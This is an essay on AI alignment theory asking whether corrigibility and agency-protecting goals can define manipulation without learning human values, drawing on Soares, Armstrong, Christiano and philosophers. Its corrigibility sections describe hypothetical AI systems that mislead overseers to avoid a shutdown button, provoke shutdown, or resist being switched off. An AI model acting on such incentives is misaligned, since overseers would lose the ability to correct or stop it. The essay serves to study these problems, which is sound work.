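# Whether defining non-manipulation and autonomy already requires learning human values

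## Protecting human agency instead of learning human values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its older programmes, value learning, aims to build an AI system that infers what people want or judge good and acts on the result. Some researchers would rather give AI systems the more modest goal of keeping people able to steer their own lives, so that nobody has to specify what those lives should contain. Such a goal has to forbid manipulation and coercion, but critics object that defining either already requires knowing a good deal about what people value. If they are right, an AI system would still have to learn about human values to pursue the more modest goal.

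### Why learn values, and why avoid it

The case for value learning starts from the problem that a machine follows its program, which may fit badly with what its programmers meant. In a paper announced in *New report* (2015) by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of very capable AI), Nate Soares gave this reason for building systems that learn what to value. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) described the most demanding version of the idea. The system infers a utility function from human behaviour, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. It then picks the actions that make that number as high as possible. A system that had learned what people care about could do better by their own standards than they do themselves, while one that only imitated them could at best match them.

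To do better than people, however, the system must know which of their actions were mistakes, and it cannot learn that from behaviour alone. For example, someone who smokes every evening may enjoy it and think the risk worthwhile, or she may want to stop and keep failing. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and Shah expected any such assumption to be easy to get wrong.

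People also reveal only a small part of what they care about through their actions, so a system that learns from those actions has to guess the rest. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks it can guess well because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. On his account, a system with a good model of how minds work could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. Whether anyone can identify human values from the evidence is therefore still disputed.

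Values also change. A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so no amount of observation would yield one consistent utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to give up on finding a person's true utility function.

People disagree about religion, work and how to bring up children, so whoever picks the values for a widely used system takes a side. Researchers also disagree about what the system should look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that a person's preferences adequately represent her values.

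### The more modest goal

An agency-protecting goal is to keep people able to choose and act for themselves, without specifying what they should choose. Suppose Maya, an accountant, asks an AI assistant to help her decide whether to retrain as a music teacher. An assistant built on value learning would estimate which career she would value more and work towards that one. An assistant with an agency-protecting goal would find out what each career requires, correct her if she had the training fees wrong, and help with whichever application she decided to send. Its goal would not favour either career. If it expected her to regret her choice, it could tell her so, but its goal would give it no reason to obstruct her.

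Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* draws a similar distinction in moral philosophy, between a morality of humanity, which concerns promoting others' welfare, and a morality of respect, which limits what we may do to others because they have authority over their own lives, even when they use it imprudently. Goals that protect human agency belong to the morality of respect.

Several researchers have tried to make this idea precise. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective for an AI system that forms no beliefs about what people want, partly because human goals are "changing and non-identifiable". Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), recommends the narrower target of keeping an AI system open to correction, instead of "encoding the totality of human morality". He calls this target more "universally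 neutral". He also favors a short list of objectives because he found in related work that alignment runs into inherent computational complexity barriers when the list grows too long.

Nayebi proves that in his model, an AI's openness to correction and its benefit to the human are logically independent. Some AI policies meet his correction requirements but do the human more harm than good on average, while others do good but resist correction. To get both, he needs extra assumptions, including that the human reliably switches the system off when its action looks harmful.

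### Corrigibility

This openness to correction is called corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct or stop it without manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines it in four parts. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report that they broke. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

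The ban on manipulation exists because an off switch is of little use if the machine can talk everyone out of using it. Soares and colleagues also argue that the incentive to manipulate arises by default. Almost any goal is better served if the system keeps pursuing it, so a system with the wrong goal has an incentive to convince its programmers that the goal is right. Making the system uncertain about its goal does not remove the difficulty. They imagine an AI system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to steer it by expressing dissatisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

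Their formal model shows how the incentive works. The system acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. If nobody presses, the system collects its ordinary utility; if somebody presses and it shuts down, it collects a fixed payoff *c*. Compare an ordinary action *a* with another action *b* for which

- V(*a*) > V(*b*), and
- P(press | *a*) > P(press | *b*),

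where V is the ordinary utility that the system gets if nobody presses the button. In words, *b* costs the system something and makes a press less likely. Let *a* be worth 10 with a 50% chance of a press, and let *b*, a misleading report, be worth 9 with a 10% chance (the figures are only for illustration). If *c* is 0, the honest course has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the misleading report has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the system misleads. If *c* is 20, the trouble runs the other way: an action worth 9 that provokes a press 90% of the time yields 0.9 + 18 = 18.9, against 15 for the honest course, and the system does something alarming in order to get itself switched off. Setting *c* to 10, the most that the system could have got without a press, removes both incentives in this example.

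The two inequalities use only probabilities and the system's own utility, so a definition of manipulation based on them would be value-free, meaning that someone could apply it using only facts about causes, information and behaviour. But Soares and colleagues state that satisfying the inequalities is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, a system might spend extra effort making sure that a new subsystem is corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might reasonably decide to leave the button alone. That behaviour satisfies both inequalities, but it is honest reassurance rather than manipulation. Soares and colleagues also did not think it would help to define deception and penalise whatever matched the definition, since the system would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition had missed.

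Later definitions of corrigibility keep the requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, counts a goal as corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid "proper" goal updates or shutdown. Under both definitions, someone has to decide what is inappropriate or proper. In the 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson more concretely requires goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. An engineer can check whether a request came through a designated channel, but cannot check in the same way whether someone was manipulated into making it.

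### The objection

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that involves no force or open threat but is still wrongful or reduces a person's autonomy, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The opposite of manipulation is legitimate influence, such as honest advice, which respects the person whose beliefs, choices or values it affects. The objection uses both terms and has three steps.

1. An agency-protecting goal must exclude manipulation and coercion. Otherwise an AI system could extract any choice it liked from people while leaving them nominally free to choose.
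2. Nobody can recognise manipulation or coercion without judgements about what people care about.
3. So an agency-protecting goal already needs the values that it was meant to do without.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Suppose the assistant tells Maya, truthfully, that music teachers earn less than accountants. That is useful advice if she has a family to support and hasn't looked up the figures. Now suppose she has already decided she can live on less, and the assistant, knowing she panics about money, brings up pay every time she mentions music. A rule against lying, such as the one Nayebi builds into his agent, would still allow this because every statement is true. The second conversation seems wrong for reasons that depend on what matters to Maya and whether the talk of pay responds to that or overrides it.

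Judgments about coercion also depend on what people value. "Take the transfer or we will dismiss you" and "take the transfer or we will move your desk" have the same form, but most people would call only the first coercive, because losing a job matters much more than moving to another desk.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, adds that human goals are "under-determined and manipulable". Even plain factual information can change what someone wants, so a rule against changing people's goals would forbid teaching them things. He knows of no principled way to distinguish good changes to someone's goals from bad ones. Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, makes the objection through a story about a valet.

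### Four ways to depend on values

"Needs the values" in step 3 could refer to any of four kinds of dependence, which differ greatly in how much they require of an AI system. Maya's assistant can illustrate each of them.

A definition contains a *designer's standard* when it includes a norm that someone chose in advance. For instance, the company behind the assistant might stipulate that raising the same drawback more than twice in a conversation counts as manipulation. The company made a value judgement when it chose that limit, but the assistant only has to count how many times the drawback has been raised.

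A definition depends on *personal values* when it refers to what the affected person actually cares about. Under such a definition, the assistant manipulates Maya if it plays on her fear about money to pull her away from music, which she cares about more. Applying the definition requires knowing about Maya herself, not just about accountants in general.

It depends on *shared judgement* when it relies on what people generally count as important, harmful or reasonable. For example, a threat to Maya counts as coercive if most people would consider carrying it out a serious harm. Byrnes allows for both when he considers AI systems that learn to tell good interactions from bad ones, as judged by humans in general and by one particular human.

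Lastly, a definition may require a *full value model*, a near-complete account of what is good for people. If the assistant manipulates Maya whenever its influence makes her life worse overall, then identifying manipulation requires knowing how her life would go in each career and how to weigh friendship, income, music and everything else in it.

How much the objection proves depends on which of these it establishes. If every workable definition of manipulation needs a full value model, designers who aim to protect agency still face the whole problem they had hoped to skip. If a designer's standard is enough, the critics have shown only that the goal of protecting agency is not neutral. It rests on someone's contestable view of how an adviser ought to behave, but the assistant can follow the rule without knowing anything about what Maya wants from life.

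The other two cases are harder to classify. A definition that refers to Maya's values might require learning one fact about her, such as whether she minds a lower salary, or it might require many. Common opinion is probably easier to learn than one person's values, but it can be wrong about Maya. She may, unusually, have wanted the job mainly for the desk by the window.

Even if the correct definition of manipulation refers to Maya's values, her assistant does not necessarily have to infer them. Its designers could do the learning themselves by interviewing users beforehand, finding out which kinds of pressure people like Maya resent, and giving the assistant a fixed list of things not to do. Alternatively, the assistant could ask Maya whether she wants to hear about pay, and drop the subject if she says no. It would then learn her answer to one question, which is much less than a utility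 function.

A system can also know about human values without doing value learning. A language model trained on a large body of human writing learns a great deal about what people care about, whether or not anyone intended it. This becomes value learning only when the system uses its estimate of what people want or judge good to decide what to do.

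## The argument that helping and manipulating cannot be told apart without values

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) describes a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants help with his will. He uses the story to examine a broader idea of corrigibility than the openness to correction that Soares and colleagues defined. He takes corrigibility to mean roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", a usage that comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system that helps people make decisions has far more opportunities to manipulate them than one that only has to leave its off switch alone.

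### The valet

The billionaire has to split his money among his grandnephews, and he asks the valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't get through them all, so the valet could sway the decision by putting a few charming pictures of one grandnephew on top. That would plainly be manipulation. A representative selection would be much better. Better still, the valet could ask how the billionaire wants to judge his grandnephews and pick photographs relevant to that.

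One question no longer solves the problem if the billionaire answers that he cares only about kindness and consideration, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it with some gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him and, if not, whether the valet should choose photographs of the flatterers anyway. He then supposes that the billionaire would admit the truth only if the valet used conversational techniques that most people would call manipulative. Keeping the billionaire in control doesn't settle these questions, because he would write one will based on what he says he wants and a different one based on what he actually likes.

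In the next case, the billionaire is going senile. He partly knows it, and he asks the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. But he underestimates his decline and is badly mistaken about what he used to be like. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is now, as he once was, or as he imagines he was. Armstrong adds that a billionaire with large, random mood swings would raise a similar question.

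In the last version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity, but he has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. He could also focus the billionaire on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or emphasize health, animals or economic development. The billionaire's ideas are vague enough to fit any of these. Whichever the valet picks, he shapes what the billionaire will value afterwards as well as where the money goes.

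Learning more about the billionaire wouldn't help the valet much in most of these cases. He already knows about the flattery. With the senile billionaire, he could know all three sets of wishes and still not know which to follow. He lacks a rule about whose wishes count, and somebody could give him one, such as "go by what your employer says today". That rule would be a designer's standard, and it might be a bad one, but the valet could follow it without studying his employer any further. It fails in the charity case, because all the billionaire wants today is a teacher.

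### The argument in four premises

Armstrong does not number his premises. Together with a second post, *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, the story of the valet supports this argument:

1. An adviser who knows more than the person she advises has to select, simplify and emphasise, and a manipulator does the same.
2. Banning particular methods is not enough, because a sufficiently capable system could bring people to the same place through pleasant, truthful conversation.
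3. So the line between helping and manipulating has to depend on the outcome, that is, on what the person ends up doing, believing or valuing, compared with some ideal version of it.
4. Judging that outcome requires knowledge of human values.

Armstrong concludes that "strong, long-term corrigibility is a subset of the problem of learning human values", and that this matters more as a system's decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting.

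### Misleading people with the truth

Armstrong makes the case for premise 1 by describing a perfectly well-meaning adviser. The adviser leaves out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones. She stresses whatever will help her listener follow the explanation and plays down whatever would confuse him. A clever manipulator would do all of this too. Even requiring both to tell the whole truth would not distinguish them, because a manipulator could still choose the order of the facts. The only difference Armstrong finds is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.

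He wrote the second post to answer a researcher he calls David, who thought there might be some acceptable way to specify manipulation, at least in principle. David replied that better understanding isn't sufficient either, and gave an example. A gambler expects slot machine A to pay 1 per pull and machine B to pay 2, but on average they pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but is right that B is better, so she plays B. Then someone shows her a long run of genuine results from B alone. Her estimate for B falls towards the correct value of 2/3, while her estimate for A stays at 1. She switches to A and earns 1/6 less per pull on average. She has made a worse choice because her beliefs became more accurate, and David would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

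Very little evidence is enough to make her prefer A. David gives each of her estimates a variance of 1. If single results also have a variance of 1, then *n* results from B that average 2/3 bring her estimate for B to (2 + 2*n*/3)/(*n* + 1). After three results this equals 1, her estimate for A, and the fourth brings it below 1. But if the informant had shown her *n* results from each machine, averaging 1/2 for A and 2/3 for B, her estimate for A would have been (1 + *n*/2)/(*n* + 1), which is lower than her estimate for B for every *n*. A rule of showing equal numbers of results from both machines would have protected her, and anyone could apply it without knowing her.

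The equal-results rule works because the example has already settled what the options are and that only the payout matters. Neither is settled for the valet. A set of photographs might be representative of the years, of the grandnephews' moods or of the family's holidays, and a set that is balanced in one respect can be lopsided in another. To decide which respect counts, he needs to know what matters to the billionaire, or at least what generally matters to people writing a will. So premise 1 holds, and it brings in either personal values or shared judgement.

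One commenter found Armstrong's account of explanation odd because it seemed to count any teacher who aims to improve her students' understanding as a manipulator. The commenter added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some groups, mainly religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He claimed only that "we have to use part of our values" to draw the distinction, not that drawing it was impossible.

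### Forbidden methods

Armstrong accepts that tricking people, threatening them, abusing them emotionally and giving them slanted information are clearly wrong, and that an AI system could plausibly learn from examples to avoid these practices. He calls such learning pointless if the system could convince anyone of anything in "a gentle and enjoyable one hour conversation". Premise 2 therefore concerns extremely persuasive systems. For less capable ones, the second post recommends banning certain practices, because explanation differs from extreme manipulation even if no sharp boundary separates them.

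The commenter who brought up teachers suggested listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, as computer security engineers do when they reject everything by default. For instance, the system might share the facts it expects to be most useful to the user. Armstrong thought that explanation could be defined but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be. David objected that usefulness was the wrong test, because telling someone a truth that only makes her sadder does her no good but doesn't seem manipulative. Estimating what would be useful to her also requires a rough model of what she wants, so this proposal depends on personal values too.

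The argument has a gap at the words "the same place". Suppose the billionaire leaves everything to his youngest grandnephew. He may have decided this because the valet hid the other albums, or because the valet, when asked, accurately reminded him that the youngest had nursed him through an illness. The will is the same in both cases, but the valet manipulated him only in the first. Leading someone to a conclusion honestly isn't manipulation just because someone could have led them there dishonestly. The one-hour conversation seems wrong because the system picked its conclusion beforehand and would have found equally pleasant words for any other. That is a fact about how the system chose what to say, which neither a list of methods nor the outcome includes.

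### Motive instead of outcome

Christiano replied to Armstrong, in a comment under the post, that corrigibility could be defined by what the system is trying to achieve instead of by its surface behaviour or long-term outcomes. He would object to a system that talked to him in order to make him value X without his knowing, however much he enjoyed the conversation. He could also ask the system what it was trying to do. If it said that it was trying to get him to believe X, he would tell it that he didn't want that sort of influence, and it would change its behaviour. If it lied, further questions would probably expose inconsistencies unless its lies were elaborate. Christiano hoped that this would give a definition without borderline cases, because a system would either answer openly and adjust or put sophisticated effort into undermining its user's understanding.

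This requires much less knowledge of human values than premise 4 claims. Christiano had argued in an essay also called *Corrigibility* (2017) that a system doesn't need a particularly accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that she does not want it to lie to her. He thought judging whether a plan would mislead someone was easy compared with devising it. He also expected early mistakes to shrink, because a system with only an approximate model of its user's preferences would still know that she wants a better one, and so would help her correct it. He called the set of good enough starting points a "basin of attraction".

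Still, the system in Christiano's essay acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how far it should defer to her. It is therefore a value learner with a modest amount to learn. It has to learn how she wants to be influenced, which depends on her personal values, but not what would make her life go well.

Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he objected that truthful answers can mislead, so the test relies heavily on the system succeeding in informing its user. He added that a scheming valet could truthfully say he was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to catch the valet, but a less serious one for the definition, since the valet has his hidden aim whether or not anybody discovers it. Christiano allowed that the definition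 might be reasonable even where nobody runs the test.

Armstrong also complained that the test is little help when the system has to work out the user's preferences, as in the charity case. A valet who favours hospitals and a valet who favours animal shelters could both sincerely say they were teaching the billionaire what makes a charity good. He would approve of either answer, and would end up with different preferences depending on which valet he employed.

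Rohin Shah used the charity case to defend the appeal to motive. Suppose the AI system talks to the billionaire about administrative costs. If it does so because focusing on those costs makes charities easier for it to evaluate, Shah counts this as incorrigible. If it does so because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal, he counts it as corrigible. The words and the donation could be identical in both cases. If Shah is right, premise 3 is false, because the outcome doesn't determine whether the system is corrigible. His view fits how people judge human advisers. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it suits the patient and a doctor who prescribes it for the commission may write the same prescription, but only the second has done something wrong.

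We need values again to say what the good motive is. Paying attention to the billionaire's frugality can't be enough, since a swindler would study it too. The system has to use what it knows for the billionaire's sake, so it needs some idea of what would help him by his own standards. Ideally, Shah would have the system lay out the ways it could convince him and ask which he would endorse. That leaves part of the judgement to the billionaire, but a commenter on the second post pointed out that it is hard to separate manipulation even from asking people about their preferences. Shah also conceded that nobody has a good definition of an AI system's motivation or a good test for a bad one, though he thought both problems looked tractable.

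Armstrong has since described corrigibility in a way closer to Shah's. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it an extension of the concept of a "well-intentioned assistant", which people know from human examples, to AI systems with superhuman abilities. A designer who followed this approach would start with shared judgement about good assistants instead of a theory of what is good for the billionaire. But Armstrong also says in the interview that we use our values to judge whether a concept has extended *well* to a new situation.

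### The honest adviser who is wrong

Wei Dai, whose comment on an earlier post had led Armstrong to write about corrigibility, imagined an adviser that would easily pass Christiano's test. It tells Christiano openly that he probably ought to value X and offers to schedule a time to go through the arguments for and against. The adviser is sincere, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some types of argument too much weight. Its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. Christiano could ask it many questions, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong view.

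Christiano regarded this as moral error, which people also risk when they think alone, and he wasn't hoping for an AI system that could eliminate it. Ordinary usage supports him, since we don't say that a sincere teacher manipulates her pupils whenever she is mistaken. So Wei Dai's example doesn't show that outcomes decide what counts as manipulation. But it does make avoiding manipulation look less valuable, since a system could never manipulate anyone and still leave people with values they would never have reached on their own.

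He also pressed Armstrong's question about whom the system should answer to. Suppose it answers to the user as he was before the conversation. Once it has convinced him of a wrong X, nothing pushes the system back towards his original belief, so there is no basin of attraction. If it answers to the user as he is now, the basin may exist, but the system can move it by changing the user. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the system to change people's values only in the ways they want, so that they are no worse off than they would be with normal reflection. Wei Dai replied that small errors about what people want here could compound. He added that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the system's own tendencies would largely determine how they do.

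Christiano agreed that these were open problems that corrigibility doesn't solve, but gave them lower priority. He also doubted that AI was a special threat in this respect. He found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values in ways they did not endorse, and had done so more than AI will.

The choice between the original and the current user resembles the valet's problem with his senile employer. The system cannot learn which user to obey from any amount of observation. Christiano made the choice himself, for reasons he could explain, and a system built to his design would include that choice as a standard set by its designer.

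### How much of human values the argument requires

Even if outcomes decided what counts as manipulation, a system might not need to know much about them. *The limits of corrigibility* describes two ways it could manage with less knowledge. The system could find a range of acceptable outcomes and aim within it. Or it could work out that a person should value whatever is hidden in a certain safe, without knowing what the safe contains. It would then know how her values depend on evidence it hasn't seen. Armstrong thinks the system would still have to do "almost all the work of establishing human values".

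He gives no argument for "almost all", and the amount of work surely depends on how wide the range is. Most people could agree, without having met the billionaire, that he shouldn't give his fortune to a fraud or leave himself with nothing to live on. A range that excludes only such outcomes needs shared judgement. The system would need something much closer to a full value model to judge which of two honest charities he ought to prefer. But a system that aims to protect his ability to choose doesn't need to judge that, because the choice is supposed to be his. A wide range still lets the valet nudge him from one acceptable charity to another. A definition that rules this out has to refer to the valet's motives or to how even-handedly the valet presents the choices.

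Armstrong himself made a weaker claim in the discussion of *How much can value learning be disentangled?*. One commenter suggested starting with an imprecise model of what people approve of and using it to restrict the system's explanations and questions. Armstrong agreed, and wrote that notions like manipulation are not fully independent of values but "don't need full human values to be defined".

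His argument supports only that weaker claim. An adviser has to choose what to say, and choosing well takes some knowledge of what matters to the person or to people in general. Somebody also has to decide which of a person's wishes count when they conflict or change. But concluding that a full value model is needed requires the premise that only outcomes can separate help from manipulation, and Shah's example gives good reason to reject that premise. The charity case remains the hardest, because the billionaire hasn't yet formed the values that a definition would refer to.

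Armstrong also claims that corrigibility adds little once a system has figured out human values. If the valet knew the billionaire's true values, keeping the billionaire in control would just mean respecting those values and not leading him away from them, so the valet might as well maximise them directly. This is a reason to give up the more modest goal of corrigibility only if the system's estimate of those values is reliable.

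### The parallel with low-impact AI

Armstrong makes the same claim about another attempt to do without human values. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general concept of low impact, so that even a powerful AI system with a dangerous goal would not change the world much. In the second post, Armstrong says he now thinks low impact cannot be defined in full generality without reference to values. If a system has a low impact by our standards but still does something useful, there is some utility function according to which that useful thing is the worst and highest-impact thing the system could have done. We have to use our values to dismiss that utility function as irrelevant.

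Alex Turner, who works on measures of impact, replied that this argument proves too much. For any action a friendly AI system takes, there is a utility function that ranks it as the worst action available, yet nobody concludes that friendly AI is impossible. An action can be friendly *for us* without being friendly by every conceivable standard, and the same is true of low impact.

Turner also denied that designers need human values to choose the standards. His own method, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, which he thought could be as trivial as staying switched on or seeing many blue pixels. A system that seizes resources becomes better at almost any goal, including seeing blue pixels, so the penalty would apply. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, one needs human values, in part, to say which utility functions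 are reasonable. Another commenter said that a system that only watched people might still be unacceptable, since many wouldn't want it to record their sex lives. Turner thought that taking steps to observe people would count as impact, but agreed that a system with a small impact allowance could still violate their values.

Turner's objection to the argument succeeds. Designers don't need a complete theory of value to set aside a standard that condemns some action. The same applies to manipulation. Some people regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and a designer who disagrees with them has made only one value judgement. The blue-pixel penalty is harder to apply to manipulation. It works because large physical effects tend to change what a system can do afterwards. A conversation that leads the billionaire to fund animal shelters instead of hospitals may leave everybody's resources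 and abilities unchanged, so this kind of penalty could easily miss it.

### Weaker kinds of corrigibility

Armstrong argues that strong corrigibility needs human values, but he recommends some techniques for a moderate version. One is indifference, which removes a system's incentive to manipulate people in certain ways, much as the right shutdown payoff did in the button example. Others are training a system to give informative and accurate answers, and using adversarial systems to reveal the hidden drawbacks of a proposed outcome. He says these techniques can at best turn manipulation into a random walk instead of a process directed at a goal. With these techniques, the valet would still influence the billionaire, but not in any chosen direction.

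Armstrong considers this "training wheels" for people who are still working out what an AI system should value, not a solution. Someone who mainly wants to protect the billionaire's agency could reasonably like it more, since nobody would be steering him any more. Wei Dai's worry about drift would remain, because a random walk can end far from where it started.

David thought the second post showed only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, and he thought it would be quite difficult to argue compellingly that no specification exists. Armstrong had considered truthfulness, lists of banned methods and improved understanding, but he did not discuss philosophers' definitions, several of which refer to the manipulator's aims or the quality of the victim's reasoning.

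## What philosophers mean by manipulation, and which values each definition uses

Philosophers who study manipulation separate two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when and why is manipulation wrong?). If someone could answer the first question without answering the second, an AI system might be able to recognise manipulation without knowing what people value.

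The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, defines manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. He thinks a manipulative act can be good, for instance when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" would rule this out. Anyone who used that definition would also concede the objection immediately, since they would have to decide what is wrongful in order to apply it. Few philosophers define manipulation this way, though Michael Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* comes close by defining manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice.

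The other definitions avoid the word "wrongful", but they use words like "relevant", "weakness" and "reason", which can bring in values less openly. Three examples of influence help show where this happens. A government prints a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets, which scares a smoker who already knew the risks into quitting. An official who wants a new bridge tells a minister only true things about it, but leaves out the repair bills. Ravi tells his friend Lena that she is the most generous person he knows, an hour before he asks to borrow her car.

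### Bypassing reason

On one common view, a manipulator gets around a person's reason. In Sunstein's version, influence is manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, although such messages probably don't work.

Read strictly, "bypassing reason" describes a psychological fact, so the definition would be value-free. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reading excludes most everyday manipulation, including guilt trips and emotional blackmail, because the victims still deliberate. The smoker thinks about her health, the minister about what the official told her, and Lena about whether to lend the car.

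On a looser reading, manipulation is any influence that works by non-rational means. That includes the lung photograph, dressing up for a job interview, and asking a bully to imagine being bullied. Someone could reply that fear of cancer is a good reason to stop smoking, and that only unreasonable appeals to emotion bypass reason. But then we need to know which appeals are unreasonable, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the definition.

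Sunstein's version also leaves open how much reflection is enough. A designer could set a standard in advance, for example by making a shopping assistant wait a day between recommending something expensive and selling it. The assistant could follow this rule without knowing anything about its customers. But the rule wouldn't help the minister, who could reflect on the briefing for a week without learning about the repair bills.

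Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulators need not bypass or damage their victims' reason. In one of his cases, a doctor thinks it would be futile to give a scarce treatment to a very ill ninety-year-old woman. She believes no treatment is ever futile and insists on having this one. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and refuses.

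The doctor said nothing false and caused no panic, but we can still say that he subverted her reason, because his choice of words led her to act against her aim of living longer. Gorin mentions another doctor who uses the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her considered judgement. An observer who knew only the wording and its effect could not tell which doctor had subverted a patient's reason. This version of the definition therefore depends on the patient's personal values.

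Gorin's hardest case involves no faulty reasoning. Jacques believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments.

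A defender of the original view could insist that Jacques's reason did fail, because he was wrong to think that a life without God was not worth living. This reply relies on a judgement about what makes life worthwhile. If the definition generally needed such judgements, it would need something close to a full value model.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator can operate. To act manipulatively is to try to move one of them away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already is. The ideals are as follows:

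- A person's beliefs are true, and she attends to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation.
- Her desires match her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- Her emotions are appropriate, and they draw her attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

This explains the bridge briefing well, because the official tries to keep a relevant fact from the minister, and Noggle explicitly counts such omissions as manipulative. The lung photograph probably isn't manipulative, because it brings the smoker's desires closer to what she already believed she should do. Whether Ravi's compliment is manipulative depends on what he is trying to do. If he is trying to get Lena to give his request more weight than she should, he resembles Noggle's Hansel, who sulks to get Chinese food although it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant.

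Noggle's ideal for desires refers to the person's own beliefs about her reasons, so it depends on personal values. His ideals for beliefs and emotions depend on judgements of relevance and appropriateness. He admits that there is no decision procedure for either, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance. The definition therefore needs something like shared judgement, which people sometimes lack.

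The abstract of *Manipulative Actions* specifies that the victim's states must fall short of the ideal "as the manipulator sees it", so Noggle judges what is ideal by the manipulator's own standard. This makes it easier for an observer to apply the definition without making value judgements. To conclude that Iago manipulates Othello, we need to know only that Iago considers Othello's jealousy unfounded.

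But the same feature makes the definition a poor rule for an AI system. Under Noggle's definition, a system with no opinion about what is relevant or appropriate could never manipulate anyone, however badly it confused people. A system with mistaken opinions could terrify patients about a vaccination appointment without manipulating them, as long as it sincerely considered terror the right response. To prevent this, designers would have to give the system good standards, which requires the value judgements that the observer could avoid.

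Some philosophers reject the manipulator's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jason Hanna, who thinks the mental state must be objectively faulty, and Anne Barnhill, who adds that the influence must typically or probably be against the person's self-interest. Hanna's version would count the vaccine case as manipulation, but it requires a judgment about which fears are objectively excessive. Barnhill's requires a view of what is good for the person, though only as far as this one decision affects her.

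All these versions also have trouble with nagging, which wears people down without misleading them. In a later book, Noggle tries to include it by saying that people who give in make a separate kind of mistake, which is acting against their better judgement. That again makes the definition depend on the victim's view of what she should do.

### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They call an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The lung photograph is not manipulative on this account, since nothing about it is hidden. The briefing is manipulative if we count the minister's reliance on her official as a vulnerability.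 Ravi's flattery is manipulative only if Lena doesn't notice what he is doing.

Covertness is a good candidate for a value-free marker of manipulation because it depends on what the person knows. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses it, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. Researchers who plant such an objective in a chatbot know it is there, so they can apply this definition without consulting anyone's values. The study also uses changes in users' beliefs to evaluate an interface that alerts people to manipulation. A change in belief alone wouldn't identify manipulation, because honest advice changes beliefs too.

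Covertness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither his methods nor his aim, and most people would still call this manipulative. The same goes for many guilt trips and much peer pressure. A navigation app that sends drivers around a closed road influences thousands of people who have no idea how it works, but it doesn't manipulate them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly concludes that more covertness will on average produce more manipulation, but that relying on it as a measure sometimes backfires.

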